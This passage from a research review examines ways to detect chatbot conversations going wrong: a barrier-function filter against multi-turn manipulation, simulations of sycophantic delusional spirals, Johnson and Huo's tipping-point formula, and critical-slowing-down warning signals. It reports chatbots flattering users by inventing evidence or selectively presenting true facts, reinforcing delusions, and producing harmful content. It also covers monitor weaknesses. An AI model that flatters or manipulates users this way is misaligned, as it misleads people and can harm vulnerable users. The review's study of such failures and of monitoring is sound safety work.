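where the maximum covers every plausible next message u, and η is a safety margin. The barrier condition has two parts. φ must be negative in the current state, so that no plausible message gets an unsafe reply, and it must also be negative in every state that such a message could lead to. If both parts hold at every turn, the conversation stays safe.

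Nobody can check every plausible message, so the filter calculates h only for the message the user sent and blocks it if h + η is zero or more. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the learned equations are accurate and the training examples include the worst possible messages, so the evidence for the filter has to come from experiments.

The filter was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 but also worked on other models. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rates of three kinds of manipulation from 57–73% to 4–33%, but it also lowered the score on a test of helpful conversation from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10. Training the filter to look one turn ahead lowered manipulation success rates in all six comparisons on two models.

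The drop in general knowledge performance depends strongly on the margin η. With η = 0, Llama-3-8B's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 66.0% to 64.5%, but with η = 0.001 it fell to 46.7%. Since h can range from −1 to 1, many harmless questions must lie extremely close to the boundary. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead applies barriers to the model's activations and adjusts the activations when they approach an unsafe region. Replacing its curved boundaries with flat ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output, so flat boundaries may not be enough.

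Hu and colleagues' filter is less suited to self-reinforcing patterns. Its hidden state depends only on the user's messages, so two conversations with identical user messages have the same state even if one chatbot replied with flattery and the other with criticism. A monitor for delusional spirals would need a state that also depends on the chatbot's replies.

### How a belief can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wrote down such a feedback loop instead of fitting one to logs. Their simulated user wonders whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the simulation it is true, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

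1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to the current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. With probability π, it chooses whatever best supports the user's stated opinion and invents evidence if necessary. Otherwise, it picks a fact at random and reports it honestly.
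4. The user updates the belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The user has to hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it to become 99% sure of it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)¹², or 0.8%. With a chatbot that always flatters, the first opinion moves the belief to 60% on one side, which makes the user more likely to repeat that opinion. The chance of ending up certain of that side is 74% after one step and 90% after two. Certainty in either direction therefore acts like an attractor, with an unstable point at 50%.

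In simulations of 100 rounds, the share of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood rose from almost none with an impartial chatbot to half with one that always flattered them. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less damage than a flattering one at every level of π, because the user's opinion didn't influence what it invented.

Banning false statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because a flattering chatbot can still choose which true facts to present. If it always chooses them to flatter, a user who states the falsehood hears support for it 64% of the time, and one who states the truth hears support for the falsehood 16% of the time. Support for the two sides balances when the user is 71% sure of the falsehood. Below that level, the facts move the user toward the truth on average, and above it they move the user further from it.

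Spirals also became much rarer when users were warned. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows that the chatbot may flatter and estimates how often it does. For some values of π, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Selected truths were more effective than inventions against informed users, probably because they are harder to recognise as flattery.

The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without a careless user or a chatbot with a plan. It can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen, because the simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot. Honest evidence from a friend or a newspaper would weaken the loop.

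Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a similar loop in the logs of the 19 people Moore and colleagues had studied. In their model, each delusional message adds to a hidden influence on later messages, and this influence then decays. They measure its strength in log-odds. An increase of 1.25 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3.5, which would raise a 10% chance to 28%.

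| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer and was, on average, the largest of the influences over the conversations. Leaving out the chatbot's influence on the user made the fit clearly worse, which supports the idea that the user and chatbot influence each other. If the model is right, a monitor should watch the chatbot's messages at least as closely as the user's.

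But these results have other possible explanations. The model that labelled each message as delusional or not also read the three messages before it, so one delusional message could make the next ones look delusional. That could account for some of the short-lived influence in the table. A lasting topic, such as whether the chatbot is conscious, could also lead to many delusional messages without any of them causing the next. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows that one speaker's messages help predict the other's, but doesn't prove that they cause them.

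### What a fitted equation can get wrong

The main practical problem is the number of parameters. In Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 dimensions, each regime has 1,600 numbers in its matrix, 40 in its offset and 820 in its description of the noise, so four regimes have almost 10,000. A 100-turn conversation provides 99 transitions of 40 numbers each, or fewer than 4,000 values. Researchers therefore have to pool many conversations, and the fitted model describes an average conversation that may not resemble the one being monitored.

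Even the simple rule needs more data than most chats provide. The standard error of the estimate of a is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), where n is the number of transitions. If a is 0.8 and there are 14 transitions, the standard error is 0.16, so the 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 and includes both a quick recovery and a runaway. Distinguishing an a of 0.95 from 1 takes about 150 transitions.

Errors in a also shift the predicted resting level. With c = 0.025, the level is 0.5 if a is 0.95, 0.83 if a is 0.97, and 2.5 if a is 0.99. When recovery is slow, a fit may predict the next turn well and still be badly wrong about where the conversation ends up.

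In one example from *Noise estimation of SDE from a single data trajectory* (2025), an equation fitted to a single trajectory missed the attractor. The true equation pulled the state x back to 0 with a force of −0.5x, but the fitted one had a nearly constant force of −0.5, which would push the state in the same direction forever.

A user who changes course can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a conversation's drift stays at 0.2 for 20 turns, then the user asks for a bedtime story, and it stays at 0.8 for another 20. A single line fitted to all 40 turns gives a = 0.95, so a disturbance would seem to take about 14 turns to halve, even though the conversation moved to its new level at once. We can fix this by including the user's messages as inputs or allowing for a switch of regime, but both require more parameters.

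Good predictions of the next turn don't rule out these mistakes, since "the same as last time" is often a good prediction too. A stricter test would fit the rule to undisturbed conversations and then use it to predict what happens after an inserted passage. If a = 0.8 is right, about half of the displacement should be gone after three turns, whereas in a random walk it would remain.

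## Predicting a tipping point from the model's internal vectors

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), two physicists at George Washington University derive a formula for how many good outputs a model will produce before it switches to bad ones. They start from the mechanism inside the model rather than fitting an equation to logs, and the formula's inputs are vectors that the model already computes.

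Johnson and Huo sort text into four types. In their main example, which is about the shape of the Earth, A is neutral text such as "Is it flat?", B is a desirable answer ("round"), D is an undesirable answer ("flat"), and C is anything else. Each type's vector is the average of the model's activations for texts of that type. Johnson and Huo call B and D "basins", though they are regions of output, not sets of starting states as in dynamical systems.

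### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is a component that decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. Real models have many heads in many layers. The theory begins with a single head, without its learned matrices, and treats each type of text as one symbol:

1. Take the dot product of the latest symbol with every symbol so far. (This is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths, so it is large for long vectors that point the same way.)
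2. Turn the dot products into attention weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Average the symbols' vectors using these weights. The result is the context vector c, which Johnson and Huo compare to a compass needle.
4. Compare c·B with c·D. At a low sampling temperature the larger one wins, and the winning symbol joins the conversation.

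Suppose the prompt favours B. The model outputs B repeatedly, and c turns towards B as the prompt's share of the attention shrinks. If B·D is larger than B·B, this brings the model closer to switching to D, because a c that points exactly at B matches D better than it matches B. Only the prompt's contribution to c keeps the model outputting B, and each new B dilutes that contribution further.

B·D exceeds B·B only if D's component along B is longer than B itself. That can't happen if all the vectors have the same length, so a delayed switch depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

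The formula follows from step 4. After n outputs of type B, the latest symbol is a B, so each prompt symbol P has a weight proportional to exp(P·B/T) and each B has one proportional to exp(B·B/T). Up to a positive factor, B's lead over D is

Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B/T) − n (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)

where the sum covers every symbol in the prompt or the conversation so far. The switch comes when the lead reaches zero, which gives

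n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The numerator is the lead that the prompt gives B, and the denominator is how much of it each new B uses up. T is an effective temperature that controls how strongly attention concentrates on the best matches. It is separate from the sampling temperature.

If D is ahead at the start, the switch is immediate and n* is 0. If B·D is smaller than B·B, every B adds to B's lead over D, and B becomes an attractor. The change between a temporary B and a lasting one is a bifurcation.

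### A conversation worked through

Johnson and Huo give an example with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation so far is ACCA, and T is 1. They try two versions of C, one pointing towards D and one pointing away from it:

| Symbol | P·B − P·D | exp(P·B) | Contribution to B's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.11 | 1.377 | 0.1515 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | −0.12 | 1.174 | −0.1408 |
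| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.12 | 0.852 | 0.1023 |
| Each new B | −0.08 | 1.896 | −0.1517 |

With C = (0.2, 0.2), the two As and two Cs give B a lead of 0.021. Dividing by 0.1517 gives 0.14, which rounds up to 1, so the model produces one good output and then switches. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), the lead is 0.508 and the formula gives about 3.3, which rounds up to 4. B is still ahead by 0.05 after three good outputs and behind by 0.10 after the fourth.

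Earlier content in a conversation might delay a switch or bring it forward. In Johnson and Huo's example, GPT-2 could give a good or bad answer to a question about vaccines, depending on what the user had already asked about the Earth's shape.

The result also depends on T. GPT-2's attention scaling implies a T of about 8, which would raise the second answer from 4 to 6.

The formula adds up the symbols in the conversation, so it ignores their order. In a single head, order can still affect the first output, when the latest symbol isn't yet a B. With C = (0.2, 0.2), the first output is B by a narrow margin after ACCA but D after AACC, although the formula gives 0.14 for both.

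A symbol whose vector is perpendicular to both B and D adds nothing to the sum. The first preprint on the theory, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), concludes from this that saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot has a negligible effect on when it switches. But it assumes, without measuring, that the vectors of polite words are nearly perpendicular to those of the substantive answers. In a real model, a polite word also changes the vectors of the words after it.

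### Tests on six small models

In February 2026, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on two models each from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a modest phone. They asked whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, which made 18 combinations of model and question. A question about the capital of France served as a control. The test had four steps:

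1. For each question, they wrote six good phrases and six bad ones, and averaged the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to get B and D.
2. They let the model add its most probable next token to the question, and computed the vector A for the lengthened text.
3. If A·D was at least as large as A·B, they predicted an immediate switch. Otherwise they calculated n*.
4. The model wrote 300 tokens. Claude then labelled each sentence as good or bad, and human labels agreed with Claude's every time.

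The vectors agreed with this sentence-level reading in 16 of the 18 cases. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13.

Both failures involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector lies close to D even though the sentence is correct. Frias found the same error in encoders given reversed instructions. This is a problem for a monitor because a chatbot correcting a delusion has to mention it.

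Getting 16 of 18 cases right is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's p-value of 0.0007 comes from comparing the result with a coin toss. A method that is right 72% of the time, like the constant guess, has about a 9% chance of getting at least 16 cases right. That calculation also assumes the cases are independent, but they come from three questions and three model families.

Most of the cases were also immediate switches, which can be predicted by checking whether A·D exceeds A·B, without the rest of the formula. At most five of the 18 cases could test the theory's most distinctive claim, that a model will switch after a predictable number of good outputs. Johnson and Huo mainly report whether the formula distinguished immediate from delayed switches, and they treat an error of one output either way as acceptable.

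The labels are another problem, because Claude counted a sentence as bad if it was false, harmful, off-topic or degenerate. Small models without chat training often ramble or repeat themselves, so an irrelevant sentence could confirm a prediction based on phrases like "The Earth is flat".

### From one head to many layers

The 2025 Jekyll-and-Hyde preprint contained an early version of the formula and one example with hand-picked vectors, in which the switch came after 10 good outputs. It didn't test a language model. Later that year, *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gave the formula in nearly its present form. It also showed GPT-2 repeating one phrase and then switching to another.

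*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), published in PNAS Nexus, reports that a real model's many layers amplify the effect found in one attention head rather than washing it out. Between the first layer and the second-to-last, the gaps between competing dot products grew by a factor of up to 617. The paper gives an accuracy of 94% on "non-ambiguous cases" from six models. This matches the February preprint, where the formula got the timing right in 15 of 16 cases after Johnson and Huo excluded two near-ties.

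In May 2026, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extended the theory to groups of tokens, whose vectors cluster and separate as they pass through the layers. It tracks C·(D − B), where C is now the average vector of the whole conversation so far. A positive value means that C has a larger dot product with D than with B. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, this value was slightly negative in the early layers for the flat Earth question, then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. For the control question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. Because the early values were close to zero, large ratios are easy to get, so the contrast with the control is more informative than the ratios themselves.

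With Pythia-12B included, the formula classified 19 of 21 cases correctly, or 18 of 19 without the near-ties. This agreement largely follows from how the observed switch is defined, as the first token at which the text's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B. For an immediate switch, the prediction comes from the same comparison. The sentence-level reading is a more independent test, but it covered only the six smaller models.

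Johnson and Huo also ran their toy vectors through a complete transformer block with 50 sets of random weights. The switch came after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for the attention head alone. This is limited evidence about trained models, because they built the block's attention by adding a little noise to the simple version, and a trained model's matrices can be very different.

The many-body version, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), derives a threshold for any number of layers. Each layer adds an average of the earlier vectors to the existing one, so the total weight doubles each time. After t layers, the vector at a given position consists of L parts prompt and 2^t − L parts B. The switch comes when the prompt's share falls to

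L/2^t = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

With the vectors from the worked example and A alone as the prompt, the threshold is 0.08/0.19, or 42%. Extra layers keep adding prompt content, so the share falls more slowly and the switch comes later.

This derivation leaves out normalisation, the feed-forward blocks and the learned matrices. When Huo and Johnson removed the first two from GPT-2, the wording of its output changed, but the model still tipped into repetition. They concede that the one-head version involves "massive over-simplifications" and list the imbalance between immediate and delayed cases as a caveat.

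### What the October 2026 coverage refers to

Several news reports in October 2026 presented the formula as new. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* (2026) attributes it to a paper by Johnson and Huo published in the journal Patterns on October 8, so the reports aren't about the PNAS Nexus article.

The Patterns paper appears to have developed from the February preprint. Radio Santa Fe's *Crean una fórmula matemática que anticipa cuándo la inteligencia artificial puede volverse peligrosa* (2026) emphasises tools that work without an internet connection, which were also the preprint's main focus. The Russian newspaper Российская газета, in *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026), reports that the formula matched 18 of 19 switches in seven models from three companies. Those numbers match the May preprint's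 result when the two near-ties are excluded, so the coverage probably isn't independent confirmation.

### Evidence from chatbots people use

These tests included no current commercial chatbots, whose internal vectors outsiders can't read. Johnson and Huo instead cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each. The study found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 responses, with rates ranging from 44% for self-harm to 66% for eating disorders.

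They match four features of that study to parts of the formula: harm varied by subject, some added context triggered it almost immediately, it escalated once it had begun, and the same prompt could give mixed results. In their view, these aren't generic properties of language models, because each follows from a different term. But we would also expect these features if safety training worked better on some subjects than on others and models tended to continue in the direction a conversation had taken. The study is consistent with the theory but can't distinguish the theory from such explanations.

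The May paper's test on the logs that Moore and colleagues collected uses more data. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the 19 users' logs. A chatbot message was more likely to be bad when a larger share of the earlier content was bad (odds ratio 4.7) and when the user's message just before it was bad (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference (1.04). Johnson and Huo argue that only their theory predicts this ranking of the three effects.

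The order of the odds ratios is weak evidence, because an odds ratio for a share depends on the unit of measurement and can't be ranked directly against one for a yes-or-no event. The result for length is also an odd confirmation, because under the theory each further good output brings a delayed switch closer, so length should matter. Within conversations, there was a real but small correlation of 0.09 between one chatbot message being bad and the next being bad, compared with −0.07 after shuffling.

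Johnson and Huo say these results confirm predictions they posted eleven months before the logs came out. The formula in the Jekyll-and-Hyde preprint does imply that bad content in the prompt makes the switch happen earlier. However, the main text discusses only single responses and doesn't rank the three influences.

### Objections and replies

A critic could say that the direction from B to D is just the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that other researchers had already linked to refusing harmful requests. Johnson and Huo reply that the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.04 for the question about the capital of France and 0.38 to 0.65 for the other three questions. The directions therefore aren't identical, but 0.65 is a substantial overlap, since two random directions would have a similarity close to 0.

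Johnson and Huo accept that safety training can move B and D far enough apart to make B a permanent attractor for particular subjects. But they argue that it can't remove the competition between them, so a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring the switch back. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute after the fact, because any switch can be taken to show that D had outcompeted B. Testing the theory therefore requires measuring the vectors beforehand.

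Johnson and Huo respond to the criticism that the theory is too simple by saying that a paper plane can't capture all the details of modern aviation either. That is a fair defence of the theory as an explanation, but a warning system has to meet a higher standard because its users need to know how often it will be wrong on the model they are running.

The formula also requires someone to define good and bad in advance. Johnson and Huo see this as an advantage, since a hospital could build B from clinical guidelines and D from documented misdiagnoses, and a law firm could use its own material. Once the vectors exist, checking each token takes only a few dot products. The method could suit a medical assistant with a known list of dangerous errors, but it suits self-reinforcing conversations less well because their endings are hard to list beforehand. For example, Anthropic probably could not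 have written six phrases for the spiritual bliss state before reading the transcripts.

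## Slow recovery and changing variance as warning signs

Many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they get close to losing a stable state. This effect is called critical slowing down, and researchers have looked for it ahead of lake pollution, epileptic seizures and market crashes. A monitor could check for it in any measurement of a conversation, without the model's internal vectors or the prewritten list of bad answers that Johnson and Huo's formula requires.

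### Why recovery slows

In the toy model of effusiveness, each reply changes x to r·x²(3 − 2x), and the gushing state vanishes when r falls below 8/9, or about 0.889. Near its resting level, the toy model behaves like the simple rule for drift, in which a share a of any disturbance carries over to the next turn. That share is the slope of the formula at the resting level, 6r·x(1 − x):

| r | Resting level | a | Turns for a disturbance to halve | Variance (noise = 1) |
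| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.88 | none | – | – | – |

The exchange becomes only a little less effusive from the first row to the third, but a disturbance takes 15 times as long to shrink by half.

The variance rises because old disturbances pile up. Each turn multiplies the existing variance by a² and adds the variance of the new noise, s². The two effects balance when V = a²V + s², which gives

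V = s²/(1 − a²)

At a = 0.5 the variance is 1.33s², and at a = 0.9 it is 5.26s², about four times as much. The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each turn's value and the previous turn's, equals a, so it rises too. It helps to check both, because a user who starts writing more erratically raises s and therefore the variance, but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged.

### Rolling windows and trend tests

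Researchers calculate these quantities over a rolling window, such as the latest 20 turns, which moves forward one turn at a time. They often test for a trend with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 has nine rising pairs and one falling pair, so τ is 0.8.

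Neighbouring 20-turn windows share 19 turns, so one odd message can create an apparent trend that lasts for many windows. A significance test that treats the windows as independent will find far too many trends. Some measurements are also autocorrelated because of how they are calculated. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 66 measurements in 202 conversations between people and language models, and found autocorrelations from 0.057 for the speed of movement between embeddings to 0.928 for running totals. At 0.928, an average over 100 turns is about as precise as an average over four independent observations. Almost none of the recent evaluations the paper surveyed correct for autocorrelation.

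Short windows cause the opposite problem, because they hide most of the rise in variance. When recovery is slow, five consecutive values lie close together, since each retains most of the previous value. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected variance within a five-turn window rises by only about 6% instead of quadrupling. Within a 50-turn window it nearly triples, but most chats are too short for a window of that length.

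### A model of failed repair

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find critical slowing down in conversations. It concerns arguments in which two people attach different feelings to the same word. For example, one says "Fine" to mean the matter is settled, and the other hears surrender. Litchiowong measures this gap, called affective divergence, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two speakers' probability distributions over emotions for the word. If "fine" is 80% approval and 20% annoyance for one speaker, and 30% approval and 70% annoyance for the other, the divergence is 0.5.

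Speakers can repair such misunderstandings by asking, acknowledging or correcting, but repair takes effort and only pays off if the other person joins in. Let q be the probability that a speaker attempts repair. Then

q(t+1) = σ(β(α·q(t) − κ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here α is the benefit of mutual repair, β is how consistently people choose the better option, and κ is the load, which is the cost of repair plus an amount that grows with the affective divergence.

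The slope of this map is never more than βα/4. If βα is 4 or less, there is a single resting level, which shifts smoothly as the load grows. If βα is above 4, there is a range of loads with two stable levels, one with frequent repair and one with almost none. The edges of this range are

κ± = α·q± − (1/β) ln(q±/(1 − q±)), where q± = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(βα)))

With α = 2 and β = 4, the edges are 0.73 and 1.27. As the load grows from 1.00 to 1.25, the repair rate falls only from 98% to 90%, but the share of a disturbance that carries over rises from 17% to 71%. Just past 1.27, the repair rate collapses to below 1%. Reducing the load to 1.2 doesn't restore it, because the state with almost no repair is stable until the load drops below 0.73. This dependence on the past, called hysteresis, would make prevention much easier than recovery.

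If the two speakers differ, instability requires the product of their βα values to exceed 16. A speaker with a value of 3, who would never tip with a similar partner, could therefore tip with a partner whose value is 6.

### Tests on Wikipedia and Reddit

Litchiowong tested the idea on 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, each with at least 10 turns. Of these, 389 ended in a personal attack and 263 stayed civil. A classifier trained on Reddit comments estimated the emotions in each message, and affective divergence compared the two speakers' emotions around words that both used, such as "article". Only 500 discussions had enough shared words to calculate it. Other measurements included lexical divergence (how few words consecutive messages share), the probability that a message is conciliatory, and toxicity.

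For each measurement, Litchiowong calculated the variance in five-turn windows and then Kendall's τ over the five turns before the attack, or before the end of a civil discussion:

| Measurement | Average τ before attacks | Average τ in civil discussions | Effect size d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of lexical divergence | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Variance of affective divergence | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
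| Variance of conciliatory messages | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Variance of toxicity | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Autocorrelation of lexical divergence | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. All the differences except the one for toxicity remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but they are small. If the values follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 to 0.36 means that a discussion heading for an attack has a more extreme trend than a civil one 56–60% of the time.

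The bigger problem is that critical slowing down predicts rising variance, but the variance fell in both groups, and it fell faster before attacks. Litchiowong argues that the variance peaks before the tipping point and then drops as the discussion settles into its new state, so the real signal is the difference between the groups. That is possible, but it would mean that the repair had already collapsed by the time the variance was measured. The explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, since either a rise or a fall in variance would support it.

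Other explanations are at least as plausible. Short, angry messages may share no words, which would hold the lexical divergence near its maximum and reduce its variance. Variance measured over a five-turn window would also barely reflect slower recovery. The study's best evidence for slowing down is that the autocorrelation of lexical divergence rose before attacks, as the theory predicts.

Litchiowong then moved the measurement back by up to three turns. These are the p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same:

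| Variance of | Not moved | One turn earlier | Two turns earlier | Three turns earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affective divergence | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.336 | 0.789 |
| Conciliatory messages | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.997 | 0.070 |
| Toxicity | 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The signal from conciliatory messages was gone one turn earlier. The signal from affective divergence was no longer significant after correction one turn earlier, and was gone two turns earlier. Toxicity gave the longest lead, but its variance was unusually low two or three turns before an attack, while slowing down predicts a rise. Litchiowong calls this a "calm before the storm" and takes the contrast to mean that toxicity reflects surface tension, while the other measurements reflect the approach to the tipping point. Toxicity would still have been more useful for a monitor because it changed earlier.

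Even the short lead for affective divergence comes from a retrospective analysis. To have enough data, Litchiowong pooled each speaker's messages from the whole discussion, so, as Litchiowong acknowledges, hostility near the end could affect the divergence measured for earlier turns. The measurements of shared words and conciliatory messages don't have this flaw, but a live monitor still wouldn't know which five turns come just before an attack.

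In a separate test that came closer to a forecast, a classifier used the first 60% of each discussion to predict whether it would end in an attack. Its score was the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random discussion that ended in an attack above a random civil one, so guessing gives 0.5. With toxicity, sentiment and lexical divergence, the AUC was 0.552. Adding the trend in the autocorrelation of sentiment raised it to 0.618, and adding the conciliatory messages raised it to 0.628. Adding affective divergence then lowered it to 0.619. Litchiowong argues that every measurement slows down near a tipping point, so a further one adds little. Differences of 0.01 are also well within the margin of error for 652 discussions. The gain from autocorrelation is larger, but as the paper says, an AUC of 0.63 is too low for decisions about individual conversations.

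The results barely carried over to 1,169 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, where a thread counted as having gone wrong if moderators had removed a comment. The effects shrank to 0.07 for affective divergence and 0.10 for conciliatory messages, and neither was significant. The only significant effect, 0.16, was for the variance of a score defined as 1 minus toxicity, which had shown no effect on Wikipedia.

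Litchiowong suggests that the threads were too short and that removals were too noisy a label. The label probably matters, since toxicity separated the groups far less clearly than on Wikipedia. Thread length is a less convincing explanation, because both tests required at least 10 turns and even threads with 13 or more showed no significant effect. Litchiowong also concedes that the Wikipedia result may not generalise. Neither test checked for hysteresis or estimated α and β, so the collapse of repair remains a hypothesis.

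All of these conversations were between people. An editor can get angry, hold a grudge or walk away, while a chatbot that agrees with everything may never need to repair anything. The study is a reason to run a similar test on chats with language models, but it isn't evidence about how those chats behave.

### When there is nothing to detect

Critical slowing down appears when a stable state gradually weakens. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) contrasts this with tipping caused by noise or by conditions that change too fast for the system to keep up. In both of those cases, variance and autocorrelation need not rise beforehand.

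In the toy model at r = 0.90, a single drop of more than 0.17 ends the gushing exchange. If r stays fixed and random variation produces such a drop about once in 100 turns, recovery is just as fast on the turn before the drop as it was at the start, so it gives no warning. Sampling constantly adds noise to language model conversations. SmolLM-135M, for example, kept falling into loops and leaving them at a fixed temperature and context length.

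Sudden pushes from outside are just as hard to anticipate. One user in Moore and colleagues' logs pasted a prepared message into new conversations to restore a chatbot's personality, which skips the gradual approach. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models remain consistent under repeated challenges, found that gradual, cumulative drift was protective. If that holds more widely, many failures come from abrupt changes, which slowing down can't predict.

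Recovery can slow before an abrupt collapse, as it does in Litchiowong's repair model. Abruptness alone therefore doesn't rule out a warning, although *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theory of self-feeding systems, claims that a whole class of them collapses without this slowing because the change is abrupt.

Researchers can also miss a warning sign by measuring the wrong variable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes a system in which one variable slows down near the tipping point while another doesn't. Embeddings are vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose that *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one of 384 equally noisy directions and stays at 0.5 in the rest. The variance in that direction quadruples, but the total variance rises by less than 1%. To detect the change, researchers would have to know the relevant direction in advance.

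Noise that is correlated over time can also produce a false signal of slowing down, according to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026). A user who begins to dwell on one subject would have this effect on a chat, even if the chatbot's own behaviour were stable. Slow recovery is also different from the risk of escape. According to *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), larger extreme values can show that a system is exploring a way out without showing that it recovers more slowly.

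### Bees, drones and students

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues confirmed that models of honeybee colonies slow down before they collapse, but found the expected signals of little use. In simulated measurements of a dying colony, they found no lasting significant trend with one year of data, however often they sampled. With 27 years of data, the trends became significant only after about 1,600 days, much longer than a colony takes to die.

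They also analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with mites and collapsed, and five were treated and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in both groups. With daily temperatures, the AUC was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation. With readings every 20 minutes, it was 0.53 and 0.38. Average temperature did best in both cases, at 0.57 and 0.66.

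With only five hives in each group, all of these scores could be the result of guessing, so the study can't show that the average is better. But its method is a good example for studies of conversations, because the indicators used only past data and the comparison included healthy hives. Proverbio and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to correlated noise and partly to temperature being a poor measure of a colony's strength. Embeddings may be an equally indirect measure of whether a conversation is healthy.

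The method has worked better in engineering. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) trimmed the propeller blades of a small drone and recorded its rotor speeds over 247 flights. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. The autocorrelation of the rotor speeds rose well before damage reached 30%. At 10% damage, when the drone still flew almost normally, a reading was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time. At 15% damage, it was higher 76% of the time.

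A drone is a feedback system, like a chat, but is far easier to monitor. Its sensors take a long series of readings in every flight, the damage stays fixed during the flight, and the researchers knew what normal flight looks like. They also compared levels of damage rather than predicting the moment of a crash. Van Beers and colleagues say that the indicator requires a healthy reference and doesn't measure the distance to the threshold.

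In a much larger study, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing down in the maths practice of 9,401 students who had dropped out, and found warnings in 88.2% of them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many students who carried on would also have set off a warning. They counted a warning whenever any of six indicators was unusually high or low twice in a row, so a warning had many ways to arise by chance.

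Saqr and colleagues also take the timing of the warnings as evidence of slowing down, since only 0.1% came in the first quarter of a student's practice. But the average student solved 178 problems and the method used a window of 50, so there was hardly any chance of a warning that early. Among students whose warnings came only in the first half, scores later rose more often than they fell, so this kind of warning may indicate that a change is coming, but not whether it will be harmful.

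### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have tested whether recovery slows before a conversation with a language model goes wrong, though some related work covers parts of the question.

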